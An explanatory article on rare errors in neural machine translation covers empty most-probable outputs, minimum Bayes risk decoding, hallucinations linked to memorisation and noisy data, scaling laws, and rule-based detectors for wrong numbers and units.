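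Most of the damage disappeared when researchers filtered out suspicious training pairs and rejected any output that shared at least half its words with the source. Adding data without filtering it may make translation worse. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that adding a noisy web crawl to clean data of the same size improved an older statistical system by 1.2 BLEU points. But noise generally harmed neural systems more than statistical ones, and one kind taught the neural systems to copy their input.

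A larger network is not an obvious fix either, because a network that fits its training data more closely will also reproduce the bad sentence pairs more closely. LLMs do sometimes copy source text. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 translated according to a formal grammar supplied in the prompt. Most of its errors were wrong words from the target vocabulary, source words left untranslated, and omissions. These kinds of errors are familiar, but the experiment does not trace them to copies in GPT-5's training data, and an unfamiliar artificial task could produce them for different reasons.

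### The most probable translation is often empty

Beam search is an approximation, so it may miss better translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this by finding the most probable output. Trying every output is impossible, but each added token lowers a partial translation's probability by multiplying it by a number below 1. A program can therefore abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than a complete one already found. This search was too slow for practical use but fast enough for an experiment on 2,169 English sentences and their German translations.

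| Search method | BLEU | Output length relative to human translation | Sentences where the search missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the network assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable output.

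Short outputs have an advantage because the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities. A good 20-token translation with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 0.0008, as in the copying example. The empty output consists of a single token, the marker that ends the sentence, so a probability of 0.001 is enough to make it more probable than the good translation. The problem gets worse as the source gets longer, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable output was almost always empty. This also explains why translations became too short when Koehn and Knowles widened the beam.

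Forbidding empty output does not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still less than half its length. A common fix is to divide a translation's log probability by its length. With this correction, exact search produced text of about the right length, but it scored 36.4 BLEU on the sentences where they could test it, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They concluded that the correction hid a fault in the network but did not fix it.

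Stahlberg and Byrne also tested a stronger, larger Transformer that their group had tuned for the 2018 WMT comparison. Its most probable output was empty for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of the smaller Transformer, but the two models differed in more than size. An older recurrent network had a lower BLEU score than the smaller Transformer but also a slightly lower rate of empty outputs (47.7%), so the fault does not always become rarer as average quality improves.

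Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that searching for the single most probable output deserves much of the blame. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But the probability of that sequence is only about 6.5 in 10²³, and a typical sequence has about 60 heads. The most probable sequence is therefore a poor indication of how the coin usually behaves.

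To see whether translation works the same way, they drew 1,000 samples per sentence from networks that translated between English and German, Nepali and Sinhala. The different translations among the 1,000 samples together accounted for 7% to 9% of the total probability on average for German and English news, and below 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. The beam search output appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the German and English sentences. When an empty output appeared, it made up about one in 1,000 samples, so it could be the most probable output and still be rare.

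Even a perfect network could rate a blank translation as the most probable one. Suppose one training pair in 1,000 has a blank translation and a long sentence has 5,000 equally good translations. The good translations together have 99.9% of the probability, but each has only about 0.0002. The blank one has 0.001, which makes it five times as probable as any single good translation. Ott and colleagues had made a similar point about copies. In such a case, neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind would help.

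However, the networks were not perfect. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of human French translations of the same English sentence and got an average BLEU score of 44.5. Pairs of samples from the network scored only 28.6, which indicates that it spread its probability over too many different outputs, including poor ones. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that researchers should judge a network by its whole range of outputs, but still raises the questions of what makes the most probable one bad and whether a better search could be useful. Both the networks and the method of choosing outputs seem to have been at fault. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extends exact search from the single most probable output to a larger group at the top of the ranking.

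LLMs compute the probability of a text in the same way, so a very short output can have the same advantage. But these experiments tested dedicated translation systems, and Pang and colleagues thought the problems with beam search might not apply to LLMs. An LLM that samples its answer would also rarely produce an output with a probability of one in a thousand, even if that were the most probable single output.

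### Choosing the output that most resembles the others

Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding as an alternative. The system draws S samples y₁, y₂, …, y_S and chooses the candidate h with the highest average similarity to them:

(u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)) / S

Here u is an automatic metric that compares two texts. The samples replace human references and usually serve as the candidates too.

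Suppose a network has only four possible outputs for *Der Hund schläft*. We can measure the similarity of two texts as twice the number of words they share divided by their total number of words, and count two empty outputs as identical. With many samples, each output's frequency is close to its probability.

| Output | Probability | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The dog is sleeping | 0.25 | 0.54 |
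| The dog sleeps | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| The dog is asleep | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average for "The dog is sleeping" is the sum of 0.25 × 1 for itself, 0.25 × 0.57 for "The dog sleeps", 0.20 × 0.75 for "The dog is asleep", and 0 for the empty output. The empty output is the most probable, but it comes last because it resembles none of the others.

Eikema and Aziz tested the method with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, an older metric based on matching words. For translation from English to Nepali, the method scored 34.9, compared with 31.3 for beam search. From English to German, it scored 31.5, below beam search's 34.9 but well above the average of 20.5 for a single sample. These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose the translations and to grade them. The method also requires more computation, since 30 samples require about 900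 comparisons.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding protects well against a strange output that stands alone, but much less well against a critical error in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Suppose a network gives 40% of the probability to "Do take more than two tablets" and 20% each to "Do not take more than two tablets", "Take no more than two tablets" and "Never take over two tablets". The correct meaning has 60% of the probability. But when similarity is measured by word overlap, the dangerous sentence has an average score of 0.86 and the best correct one has 0.82, so the method chooses the dangerous sentence because it shares so many words with the others. A better metric can prevent this, but Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment with COMET showed that a trained metric can also fail to catch wrong numbers.

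### Text with no basis in the source

Hallucinations looked stranger than the other errors, and researchers first studied them by provoking them. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) did this with a simple search. According to *Hallucination*, an undated blog post that explains the study, they inserted one extra token into sentences that a German–English network translated well. They counted a hallucination when the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one.

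The blog post reports that the experiment found an insertion that caused trouble for 73% of test sentences when the system took the most probable token at each step, and for 48% with beam search. A small Transformer was vulnerable about 15% of the time. The experiment deliberately searched for such insertions, trying several groups of tokens and several positions, so these rates do not measure how often a typing error would have the same effect. Training on altered sentences reduced the problem considerably, but mainly for the kinds of insertion used in training.

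Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt suspected that the vulnerable sentences were those a network had memorised. They drew on the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's theory that memorising can be useful when data contains many rare types of example. If a type appears in only one training sentence, remembering that sentence may be the best way to handle the next one like it.

To measure memorisation, they trained ten small Transformers on different random parts of a set of 160,000 German–English pairs. A sentence's memorisation value was the average score of its translation by networks that had trained on it, minus the average score by networks that had not. A high value meant that a network could translate the sentence only if it had trained on it. The most memorised examples were odd ones, such as a German sentence made up only of repetitions of *mjam*, paired with "gobble, gobble, gobble".

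They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and inserted each of 30 common words at the start of each sentence. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only 1 of the random ones. Of the 3,000 insertions into each group, 431 (about 14%) caused hallucinations in the memorised sentences, compared with 1 in the random sentences.

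The size of the effect depended on how Raunak and colleagues measured memorisation. The figures above come from a metric that compares short sequences of letters. When they counted only translations that matched the reference exactly, the contrast fell to 8 sentences against 4. Memorised sentences are also unusual in other ways that may make them fragile, so the result is strong evidence of a link but weaker evidence that memorisation causes the failure.

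A second experiment examined hallucinations that occur when the source has not been altered. The same researchers added about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs, arranged in different patterns, to the training data and looked at how each network translated 21 German sentences.

- When they paired many different source sentences with the same few unrelated translations, the network hallucinated on 9 of the 21 sentences, none of which it had seen in training. In 8 of these cases, the output exactly matched a sentence from the training data. One complaint about an unpleasant situation became "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".
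- When they repeated the 21 source sentences, each time with a different unrelated translation, the network got stuck in repetitive phrases on 16 of the 21.

The network trained without added noise did not hallucinate on any of the 21 sentences, but it had a lower BLEU score on an ordinary test set, 33.65 against 34.03 for the network that repeated itself. A developer who looked only at the average score would have chosen the damaged network. Noise made up about 12% of the data, far more than a careful developer would accept, and it directly or indirectly targeted most of the 21 sentences. Still, the experiment shows that bad data can seriously damage translations of particular sentences without lowering the average score.

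Developers often create more training data by having a network translate existing text. This can multiply errors, because another network trained on the new sentence pairs can learn the first one's mistakes. Raunak and colleagues had the networks translate a million English sentences in this way and used a program to count likely hallucinations. The network trained on many sources with the same few translations produced 7,280, while the one trained on repeated sources produced 3, although the program was poor at detecting repetitive output.

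#### Hallucinations in ordinary use

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) searched for hallucinations in translations of ordinary text, without planting noise or altering the source. They trained a German–English Transformer on part of a standard dataset and had it translate about 1.3 million other sentences. They used several detection methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators examined 3,415 of them.

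Translators checked only the suspicious translations among 1.3 million sentences. They judged 60% of these correct and found 294 hallucinations. That is at least about 0.02% of all the sentences, since the unchecked translations may contain more. In one case, a German complaint that bus and underground tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm, became an English sentence with no visible error: "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

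The translators found 44 different outputs unrelated to the source. Only 4 were exact copies of sentences in the training data, though others contained long passages that occurred often in it. Noise and memorisation therefore seem to contribute to hallucinations in ordinary use, but less directly than the planted examples suggest.

The best detector that needed no human reference was the network's own average log-probability per token:

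(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Here p₁ to p_L are the probabilities of the L tokens in the output. Most hallucinations had low values, which indicate low confidence. A reference-free version of COMET did much worse, missing nearly all of the outputs that had no connection to the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) identifies two other signs inside the network. When the network hallucinated, it tended to rely on only a few source tokens, and this reliance changed little as the output went on.

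Most of the hallucinations were easy to repair. For each of 200 suspicious translations, Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, and a program chose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. So in most cases the network could translate the sentence, even though its first attempt was wrong. Outputs with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair.

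#### Larger networks and smaller languages

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence on model size. The researchers tested three sizes of M2M-100, a network that translates among 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a compact network trained to imitate the largest one. The table gives average hallucination rates for translation between English and 32 other languages.

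| Network | Parameters | Low-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

Making the network 29 times larger removed all detected hallucinations in high-resource languages and 87% of those in medium-resource languages. The high-resource result comes from about 20,000 translations, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.015%. In low-resource languages, the average rate fell by only about a quarter, and a few languages with very high rates account for much of that average. The median rate in low-resource languages fell from 2.9% for the small network to 1.4% for the medium one, then rose to 2.2% for the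 large one.

SMaLL100 did far better in low-resource languages than networks many times its size. Its developers had given every pair of languages equal weight in training and used a smaller decoder, which may have made the network rely more on the source text. Its translations were not necessarily better in other respects, but the result suggests that for low-resource languages, the choice and balance of training data mattered more than the number of parameters.

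Some hallucinations contained toxic language, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil. Different networks produced the same toxic sentences for different sources, and Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found exact matches in the web data behind the training set. Larger networks did not reliably avoid them. Medical texts did not cause consistently more hallucinations than Wikipedia articles. Earlier studies had found that specialised subjects made hallucination worse, but they used networks trained on much narrower data.

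The researchers also tried replacing each hallucination with another network's translation. Networks of the M2M-100 family often failed on the same sentences, particularly when the output was fluent but unrelated to the source. A network from a different family, trained on different data, worked much better. A larger network of the same family is therefore a less reliable check than it may seem.

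"Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models" tested one LLM, the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023, by making small changes to English sentences. For low-resource languages, ChatGPT hallucinated on 0.059% of the altered sentences, compared with 0.296% for the largest M2M-100 model. For medium-resource languages, it hallucinated on 0.183%, compared with 0.017% for M2M-100. Its errors also differed in kind, as it sometimes answered in the wrong language, continued past the end of the translation, or said that it could not translate the sentence. Most of these errors disappeared when it tried again.

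The test showed that an LLM also hallucinated, but not that memorised sentences or mismatched pairs were the cause. The comparison on unaltered text left out ChatGPT because the detection method needed access to the network's internals.

### Deleting a single character

An experiment published in 2022 tested how translation networks respond when a sentence is missing a single character. The researchers trained networks to translate between Chinese and English one character at a time, to avoid complications from splitting words into pieces. They kept only test sentences that a network translated well, with a BLEU score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then deleted each character in turn. With one million training sentences, they found 18 severe errors in 14,722 trials, or 0.12%.

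The 0.12% rate is per deletion, not per sentence. A 30-character sentence has 30 possible single-character deletions, so if the errors were independent, about 3.6% of such sentences would have at least one deletion that caused a severe error. A person who accidentally leaves out one character has only a 0.12% chance of causing one. The average effect was much milder, with BLEU falling steadily as the researchers removed more characters.

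The amount of training data affected both the number of severe errors and their kinds. But the effect is hard to measure precisely with so few errors. Suppose ten times as much data cut the count from 18 to 9 in the same number of trials. Two networks with the same true error rate would differ by at least that much about one time in eight, so even this halving would be weak evidence of improvement.

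More data should help a network handle common slips, because large text collections contain many of them. It is less likely to cover every possible deletion in every sentence, and some deletions do change the meaning, especially in Chinese, where a single character is often a whole word. Current LLMs mostly process longer pieces of text and were trained on many typing errors, so 0.12% is not a reliable estimate for them and could be too high or too low.

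## Scaling laws and the rare errors an average hides, 2020–2024

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that predicts how a network's average loss falls as developers add parameters, training data or computing power. Researchers fitted these formulas for language models around 2020 and for translation soon afterwards. They are accurate enough to help a developer decide whether a larger network is worth its cost. But they predict only the average loss, which can fall without much change in how often the network leaves out a "not".

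### A formula for the average loss

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained 95 Transformers at Google to translate between English and German. They used 2.2 billion sentence pairs, so that a shortage of data would not hold back the larger networks, and varied the number of layers in the encoder and the decoder from 2 to 64. The loss on each test set closely followed this formula:

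L = α × (E₀/E)^p × (D₀/D)^q + L∞

Here L is the predicted loss per token, and E and D are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and the decoder, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. E₀ and D₀, about 126 million and 151 million, are the corresponding numbers for a baseline network with six layers in each part. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the loss falls as each part grows. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain if the network were infinitely large, and α is the amount by which the baseline network's loss exceeds L∞. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted α, p, q and L∞ separately for each test set.

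On one test set, the formula explained 99.4% of the variation in loss, compared with 78.8% for a simpler formula based only on the total number of parameters. It also predicted the losses of larger networks that were not used to fit it. The formula still held when Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2022) later extended the study to 200 networks of up to 4 billion parameters and to translation between English and Chinese.

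They plotted the fitted exponents without listing their values, but q was larger than p on every test set, so enlarging the decoder lowered the loss more than enlarging the encoder by the same factor. If both parts grow in proportion, the formula simplifies to a single power of the network's size, with the exponent p + q. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses this simpler version for multilingual networks.

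Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.3, α is 0.2 and L∞ is 0.8. These values are made up, but they give losses close to those in the English–German experiments.

| Network | Loss above the irreducible level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Encoder twice as large | 0.174 | 0.974 |
| Decoder twice as large | 0.162 | 0.962 |
| Both twice as large | 0.141 | 0.941 |
| Both four times as large | 0.100 | 0.900 |
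| Both 100 times as large | 0.020 | 0.820 |

Each doubling of the whole network removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.059 and the second by only 0.041. A loss of 1.000 means that the network assigned the human translator's next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. Doubling the network raises this to 39%, and even an infinitely large network would reach only 45%.

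That ceiling is low because a sentence usually has more than one good translation. In the earlier example of "car" and "automobile", a network that has learned the 70–30 split exactly will still have an average loss of 0.61 on that word, although both words are correct. The irreducible loss therefore includes harmless variation in phrasing as well as unavoidable errors, and it cannot be read as an error rate because the formula does not separate the two.

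### When lower loss did not mean better translations

Ghorbani and colleagues used two kinds of test set. For English to German, some contained English text that professionals had translated into German. Others contained German text that people had translated into English, so the model's input was the translation and the reference was the original German.

Larger networks had lower losses both on text originally written in German and on text originally written in English. On the German-original text, BLEU and BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model, rose as the loss fell. On the English-original text, both scores improved up to a certain network size and then got worse. The largest networks scored below the medium-sized ones throughout training, so longer training did not cause the decline.

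The removable loss also fell below 0.05 at a much smaller network size on text originally written in English. A network 2.5 times the size of the baseline was enough on every such test set, while text originally written in German required a network about 11 times as large. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that translated German takes less capacity to predict because its wording is less varied.

The test sets on which BLEU got worse are closer to ordinary use, because people normally give a translator original text. But it is doubtful that the translations themselves got worse. The references for those test sets were human translations, which tend to follow the source language, and a large network that writes more natural German may match them less well. Ghorbani and colleagues also kept the beam search settings that suited the baseline network, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.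 No human evaluators compared the outputs, so it is unknown whether readers would have preferred the larger networks' translations.

At the same loss, networks with an enlarged encoder scored higher on BLEU than those with an enlarged decoder. A developer who considered only the loss would therefore put too many of the extra parameters into the decoder.

In a separate experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used a network of 380 million parameters to translate German web pages into English, then trained new networks on the resulting pairs. As the new networks grew, the test loss stopped improving at about 400 million parameters and then rose, even though the training loss continued to fall. They suspected that a network can't benefit from being much larger than the one that produced its data, but left this for others to test. This would be a serious limitation, because a growing share of the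 text on the web is machine translation.

### Adding data instead of parameters

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the amount of training data as well as the size of the network. Their networks were far smaller than Google's, with between 393,000 and 56 million parameters. They adapted a formula from earlier work on language models:

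L = ((N₀/N)^(a/b) + T₀/T)^b

N is the number of parameters, T is the amount of training text in bytes, and N₀ and T₀ are fitted constants. If there is plenty of data, the loss falls as N^(−a). If the network is large enough, the loss falls as T^(−b). The last two columns of the table are calculated from these exponents, and each applies only when the other quantity, N or T, is large enough not to limit the loss.

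| Translation into English from | Exponent for parameters (a) | Exponent for data (b) | Fall in loss from doubling parameters | Fall in loss from doubling data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 7% | 23% |
| German | 0.13 | 0.35 | 9% | 22% |
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.43 | 8% | 26% |

For Chinese, halving the loss would take about five times as much data, or about 320 times as many parameters. This extrapolation is too optimistic because the formula has no irreducible loss, so it predicts that the loss will eventually reach zero. Ghorbani and colleagues thought that Gordon's networks were too small for the irreducible loss to show up. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) also found that loss falls as a power of the number of training examples, but its formula levels off at a constant as the data becomes unlimited. In that study, networks of five different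 shapes followed the same data curve once the researchers allowed for differences in capacity.

Gordon and colleagues found that BLEU rose exponentially as the loss fell, although the relationship became noisy for scores below 15. They used this relationship to estimate the cost of improving translation from Tagalog or Swahili into English, where they had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs. They predicted that spending $60,000 on human translations would roughly double the data and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. They cautioned that a predictably high BLEU score does not mean that translation for a language is solved, especially when the test data covers a narrow range of subjects.

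Their formula broke down on very small datasets because of rare words. With less than about 5 megabytes of text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the loss stayed high instead of following the curve. About half of the tokens in the vocabulary never appeared in the training data. When Gordon and colleagues split words into smaller pieces, using a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens, the loss followed the curve again because the network had many more chances to learn each piece.

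### Why rare items need so much data

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a much simpler learner to find out where such curves might come from. The learner memorises every example but can't generalise, so it gives the right answer only for items it has seen before. An item could be a word, an idiom or a date format.

Suppose item i makes up a share θᵢ of all the text. The chance that it is missing from n training examples is (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, and the chance that it comes up next is θᵢ. The learner's expected error rate is the sum over all items:

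error rate = θ₁(1 − θ₁)ⁿ + θ₂(1 − θ₂)ⁿ + θ₃(1 − θ₃)ⁿ + …

Now suppose the frequencies follow a power law in which the share of item i is roughly 1/i². The result then takes three steps.

1. An item with a share of 1/n should appear about once in n examples. The learner has almost certainly seen items that are much more common than this, and has probably missed those that are much rarer.
2. The share 1/i² equals 1/n when i is √n. So the learner knows roughly the first √n items.
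3. The remaining items together make up about 1/√n of the text, because the sum of 1/i² over all i above some large number k is about 1/k.

The error rate is therefore about 1/√n. Hutter's more careful calculation gives 0.886/√n, or 0.89% after 10,000 examples and 0.089% after a million. Cutting the error rate to a tenth takes 100 times as much data.

In general, if the share of item i falls as 1/i^(1+a), the error rate falls as 1/n^(a/(1+a)). The 1/i² case has a = 1. With a = 0.5, cutting the error rate tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, and with a = 0.1 it takes 100 billion times as much. Zipf's law for ordinary words corresponds to a close to 0. The formula fails at a = 0 because the shares would add up to infinity, so the pattern has to break off somewhere. Hutter tested the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appeared only once. The error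 rate roughly followed a power law at first, then fell faster as the supply of new words ran out.

A learner picks up any particular item quickly. If an item makes up one millionth of the text, the chance that the learner has never seen it is 37% after a million examples but only 0.005% after ten million. But overall progress is slow because the remaining errors involve rarer and rarer items. This may be why examples of bad translations go out of date so quickly. A larger dataset fixes most of the failures people have noticed, and those left are mostly ones nobody has written down.

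The derivation assumes that a learner must see an item to get it right, and that seeing it once is enough. The second assumption is false for real networks. Koehn and Knowles found that a neural translator got only about half of the words it had seen exactly once right. If a network needs ten examples of each item, it needs ten times as much data to reach the same error rate, but cutting that rate tenfold still takes a hundredfold increase in data.

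Generalisation matters more, because one rule can cover a huge number of items that the network has never seen. A network that has learned to translate "36 yards" and "38 yards" doesn't need to see "37 yards". It can also build an unfamiliar compound from familiar pieces, as in Gordon's experiment with smaller tokens. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with networks that infer hidden rules from artificial data. The networks' error rate stays high until they have enough examples to work out the rules, then drops steeply.

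However, rules and exceptions also vary in frequency. A network may need only a few examples to learn how German forms plurals, but it must learn each irregular plural and each idiom separately. If their frequencies follow a power law, the same arithmetic applies. Hutter noted that his analysis would nearly carry over if similar inputs could be sorted into fixed groups in advance, but he thought it more likely that the groups change as the learner sees more data, which would alter the curve. The square-root law therefore shows how a long list of rare cases can make progress slow even for a learner that never forgets, but it does not predict how quickly translation systems will improve.

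### Counting rare errors directly

Some rare errors involve common words such as "feet". A training set of millions of sentences contains many translations of "feet", but also a great many German sentences with a number followed by *Meter*. When a network trained on it turns "6 feet apart" into "6 Meter", it may be generalising too readily from that common pattern.

Raunak and colleagues built SALTED to count errors of this kind. Its detectors are small programs that compare a source sentence with its translation, without a human reference translation, and flag violations of a written rule. The rule for physical units is that the translation must keep the source's unit. Even a correct conversion of 10 miles to 16 kilometres counts as an error, because the researchers did not trust translation networks to do arithmetic consistently.

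The detector for units has a table of acceptable translations, such as *Fuß* and *Füße* for "feet". It flags a translation when the source sentence contains a number followed by a unit and the translation contains none of the acceptable words. The first version also flagged units without a number, as in "every inch of the main street", and only 72 of 100 flagged translations were wrong. Requiring a number before the unit increased this to 94, and correcting the table increased it to 100.

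The other main detectors work in different ways:

- The number detector extracts the digits from the source and generates every acceptable form, so that "2:00" may become "14:00" and "12" may become *zwölf*. It flags a translation that contains none of these.
- The detector for dropped content uses a separate program to match source words with words in the translation. It flags a sentence of fewer than 50 tokens if more than ten of its content words have no match.
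- The hallucination detector looks for phrases that repeat many times, and for identical translations of at least five source sentences of different lengths.

A single missing "not" is far below the threshold for dropped content, and a fluent hallucination that occurs only once will go unflagged. But some of the flagged errors are minor, such as a German sentence that had "the whole year" where the English had "throughout 2020".

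Of the 318 errors that the detectors flagged in Google's translations of 100,000 sentences, 165 were dropped content, 96 were wrong numbers and 46 were wrong units. Amazon's translator had 54 errors in total and Microsoft's had 25. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, so the low count for its own system deserves some caution. They also used the winner of WMT's 2021 news comparison to translate a million sentences and found 1,226 errors, a rate of 0.12%. That is less than half of Google's rate but nearly five times Microsoft's, so the system that won on average quality did not have the fewest rare errors.

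Raunak and colleagues also trained three English–German networks of the same design on different subsets of the same data. They measured BLEU on a standard test set and ran the detectors on translations of a million sentences.

| Training data | Sentence pairs | BLEU | All flagged errors | Dropped content | Wrong numbers | Wrong units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 48.2 million | 32.4 | 2,093 | 742 | 1,000 | 141 |
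| After standard filtering | 36.9 million | 31.4 | 1,069 | 309 | 503 | 151 |
| After filtering with the detectors | 41.7 million | 32.9 | 1,041 | 365 | 429 | 126 |

The network trained on all the data had a higher BLEU score than the one trained on the standard selection, but about twice as many flagged errors. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that filtering did harm. Filtering with the detectors raised BLEU and reduced flagged errors, which suggests that bad training pairs cause many of the wrong numbers. But it hardly reduced errors in units, probably because removing bad examples does not add good ones.

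Raunak and colleagues took correct sentence pairs and swapped the units in both languages, so that a fossil tooth 43 mm long became 43 feet long. They then trained the network further on a mixture of these sentences and ordinary ones. With 20,000 artificial pairs, unit errors in 100,000 translations fell from 19 to 2, and BLEU did not change. The remaining errors were in sentences where the network had dropped a whole clause, including the unit, which this kind of training can't fix.

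A reduction of about 90% in one kind of error is impressive for 20,000 well-chosen sentences, since a tenfold reduction under Hutter's square-root law would take 100 times as much data. But someone first had to notice the problem with units, write a rule for it and build a table of translations. The same detector also helped to select the training examples and to count the errors afterwards, so the network may have learned to satisfy the rule more thoroughly than it learned to handle units. Repeating the process for every kind of rare error would be slow, and impossible for kinds that nobody has thought of.

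Swapping units also made it easier to find new errors. Raunak and colleagues created about 204,000 English sentences this way, and one of their networks made 4,503 unit errors on them, a rate of 2.2%. Some of the sentences were odd, which may have made them harder to translate. Still, the result suggests that unit errors are rare in ordinary text partly because most sentences contain no units. Someone who translates building instructions could see unit errors far more often than the overall rate implies.

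An automatic metric would have been little help in finding these errors. Raunak and colleagues used a version of COMET that needs no reference to score a million translations, including 100 with confirmed unit errors. Only 3 of those 100 were among the 100,000 lowest-scoring translations, while a random sample of the same size would have included about 10.

### Larger networks on noisy text

SALTED compared different systems, so its counts can't isolate the effect of size. In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024) compared networks of different sizes from one family, NLLB-200, which Meta built to translate among 200 languages. They collected 1,001 Indonesian posts from Twitter, labelled each for ten kinds of noise, such as slang, dialect and spelling mistakes, and had four versions of NLLB-200 translate them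 into Chinese. Human annotators then marked the errors in the translations.

The two lowest scores came from distilled networks, which Meta had trained to imitate a larger one, so comparing the two ordinary versions is the fairest test of size. The larger one did better overall, with a BLEU score of 14.0 against 12.6 and a human quality score of 12.2 out of 100 against 10.7, though both versions scored very low. The counts for particular errors were less consistent.

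| Noise in the post | Error in the translation | 1.3 billion parameters | 3.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | Hallucination | 85 | 67 |
| Slang | Omission | 295 | 330 |
| Spoken language | Hallucination | 65 | 48 |
| Spoken language | Addition | 11 | 24 |
| Dialect | Hallucination | 23 | 14 |
| Dialect | Mistranslation | 84 | 89 |
| Several languages mixed | Hallucination | 32 | 23 |
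| Several languages mixed | Mistranslation | 148 | 155 |

The larger network hallucinated less on all four kinds of noise in the table, but it left out more content when a post contained slang and added more when a post imitated speech. A post with several kinds of noise counts in several rows, so the rows are not independent. With only about 1,000 posts, small differences such as 84 versus 89 may well be due to chance.

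Supryadi and colleagues fitted trends across all four networks and found that larger ones made fewer accuracy errors on long sentences with slang or bad grammar, although they tended to leave more words untranslated. On short sentences, omissions linked to slang, dialect and insults increased with size. The distilled networks complicate these trends, because the one with 1.3 billion parameters made fewer mistranslations than the one with 600 million but more omissions and additions, and its BLEU score was slightly lower.

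Larger networks aren't necessarily worse at slang. An omission can be an improvement if a smaller network would have invented something instead, and the table doesn't show how often that happened. But the difference would matter to a user who relies on a translation being complete, and the higher overall score doesn't show it.

### Three different claims about the limits of scaling

People who doubt that scaling will make translation reliable may mean that scaling stops helping, that it helps rare cases more slowly than common ones, or that it can't eliminate errors because some source texts are ambiguous. These claims are easy to confuse because the curve flattens out in each case.

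Suppose a system makes errors in 0.1% of sentences. Ambiguous sources account for 0.02%, which more data doesn't reduce, and the other 0.08% falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data. With 100 times as much data the total is 0.028%, and with 10,000 times as much it is 0.021%. The second increase removes nine tenths of the remaining reducible errors, but a developer who saw only those two totals might decide that scaling had stopped working.

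Scaling did not generally stop helping the networks of this period. The evidence that it did comes from particular bottlenecks. Networks trained on machine translations stopped improving at about 400 million parameters, and more data can't correct a search method that always picks the most common word. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that with good data, the loss kept falling up to the largest networks they trained. The largest M2M-100 network also eliminated all detected hallucinations in high-resource languages.

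The claim that scaling helps rare cases more slowly has better support. Hutter's derivation explains why this should happen, and Guerreiro and colleagues found that larger networks reduced hallucinations far less in low-resource languages than in others. But nobody in these studies counted critical errors across a long series of network sizes, so the exponent for such errors is unknown and may differ from one kind of error to another. SALTED's artificial sentences show that the right data can reduce one kind very quickly.

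Training can't resolve an ambiguity when the input lacks the necessary information. Chinese has eight common words for "cousin", depending on the person's sex, whether they are older or younger than the speaker, and the side of the family. A system that receives only the sentence "My cousin is a doctor" can learn which word is most likely, but it will be wrong whenever another word is correct. This limit is narrower than people tend to assume, because a longer document might contain the answer, and a system that could ask the user would not have to guess.

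Most of the errors that SALTED found were in unambiguous text. "Stay 6 feet apart", for example, has only one reasonable meaning, and a competent human translator would get it right.

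## Language models replace dedicated translators, 2023–2026

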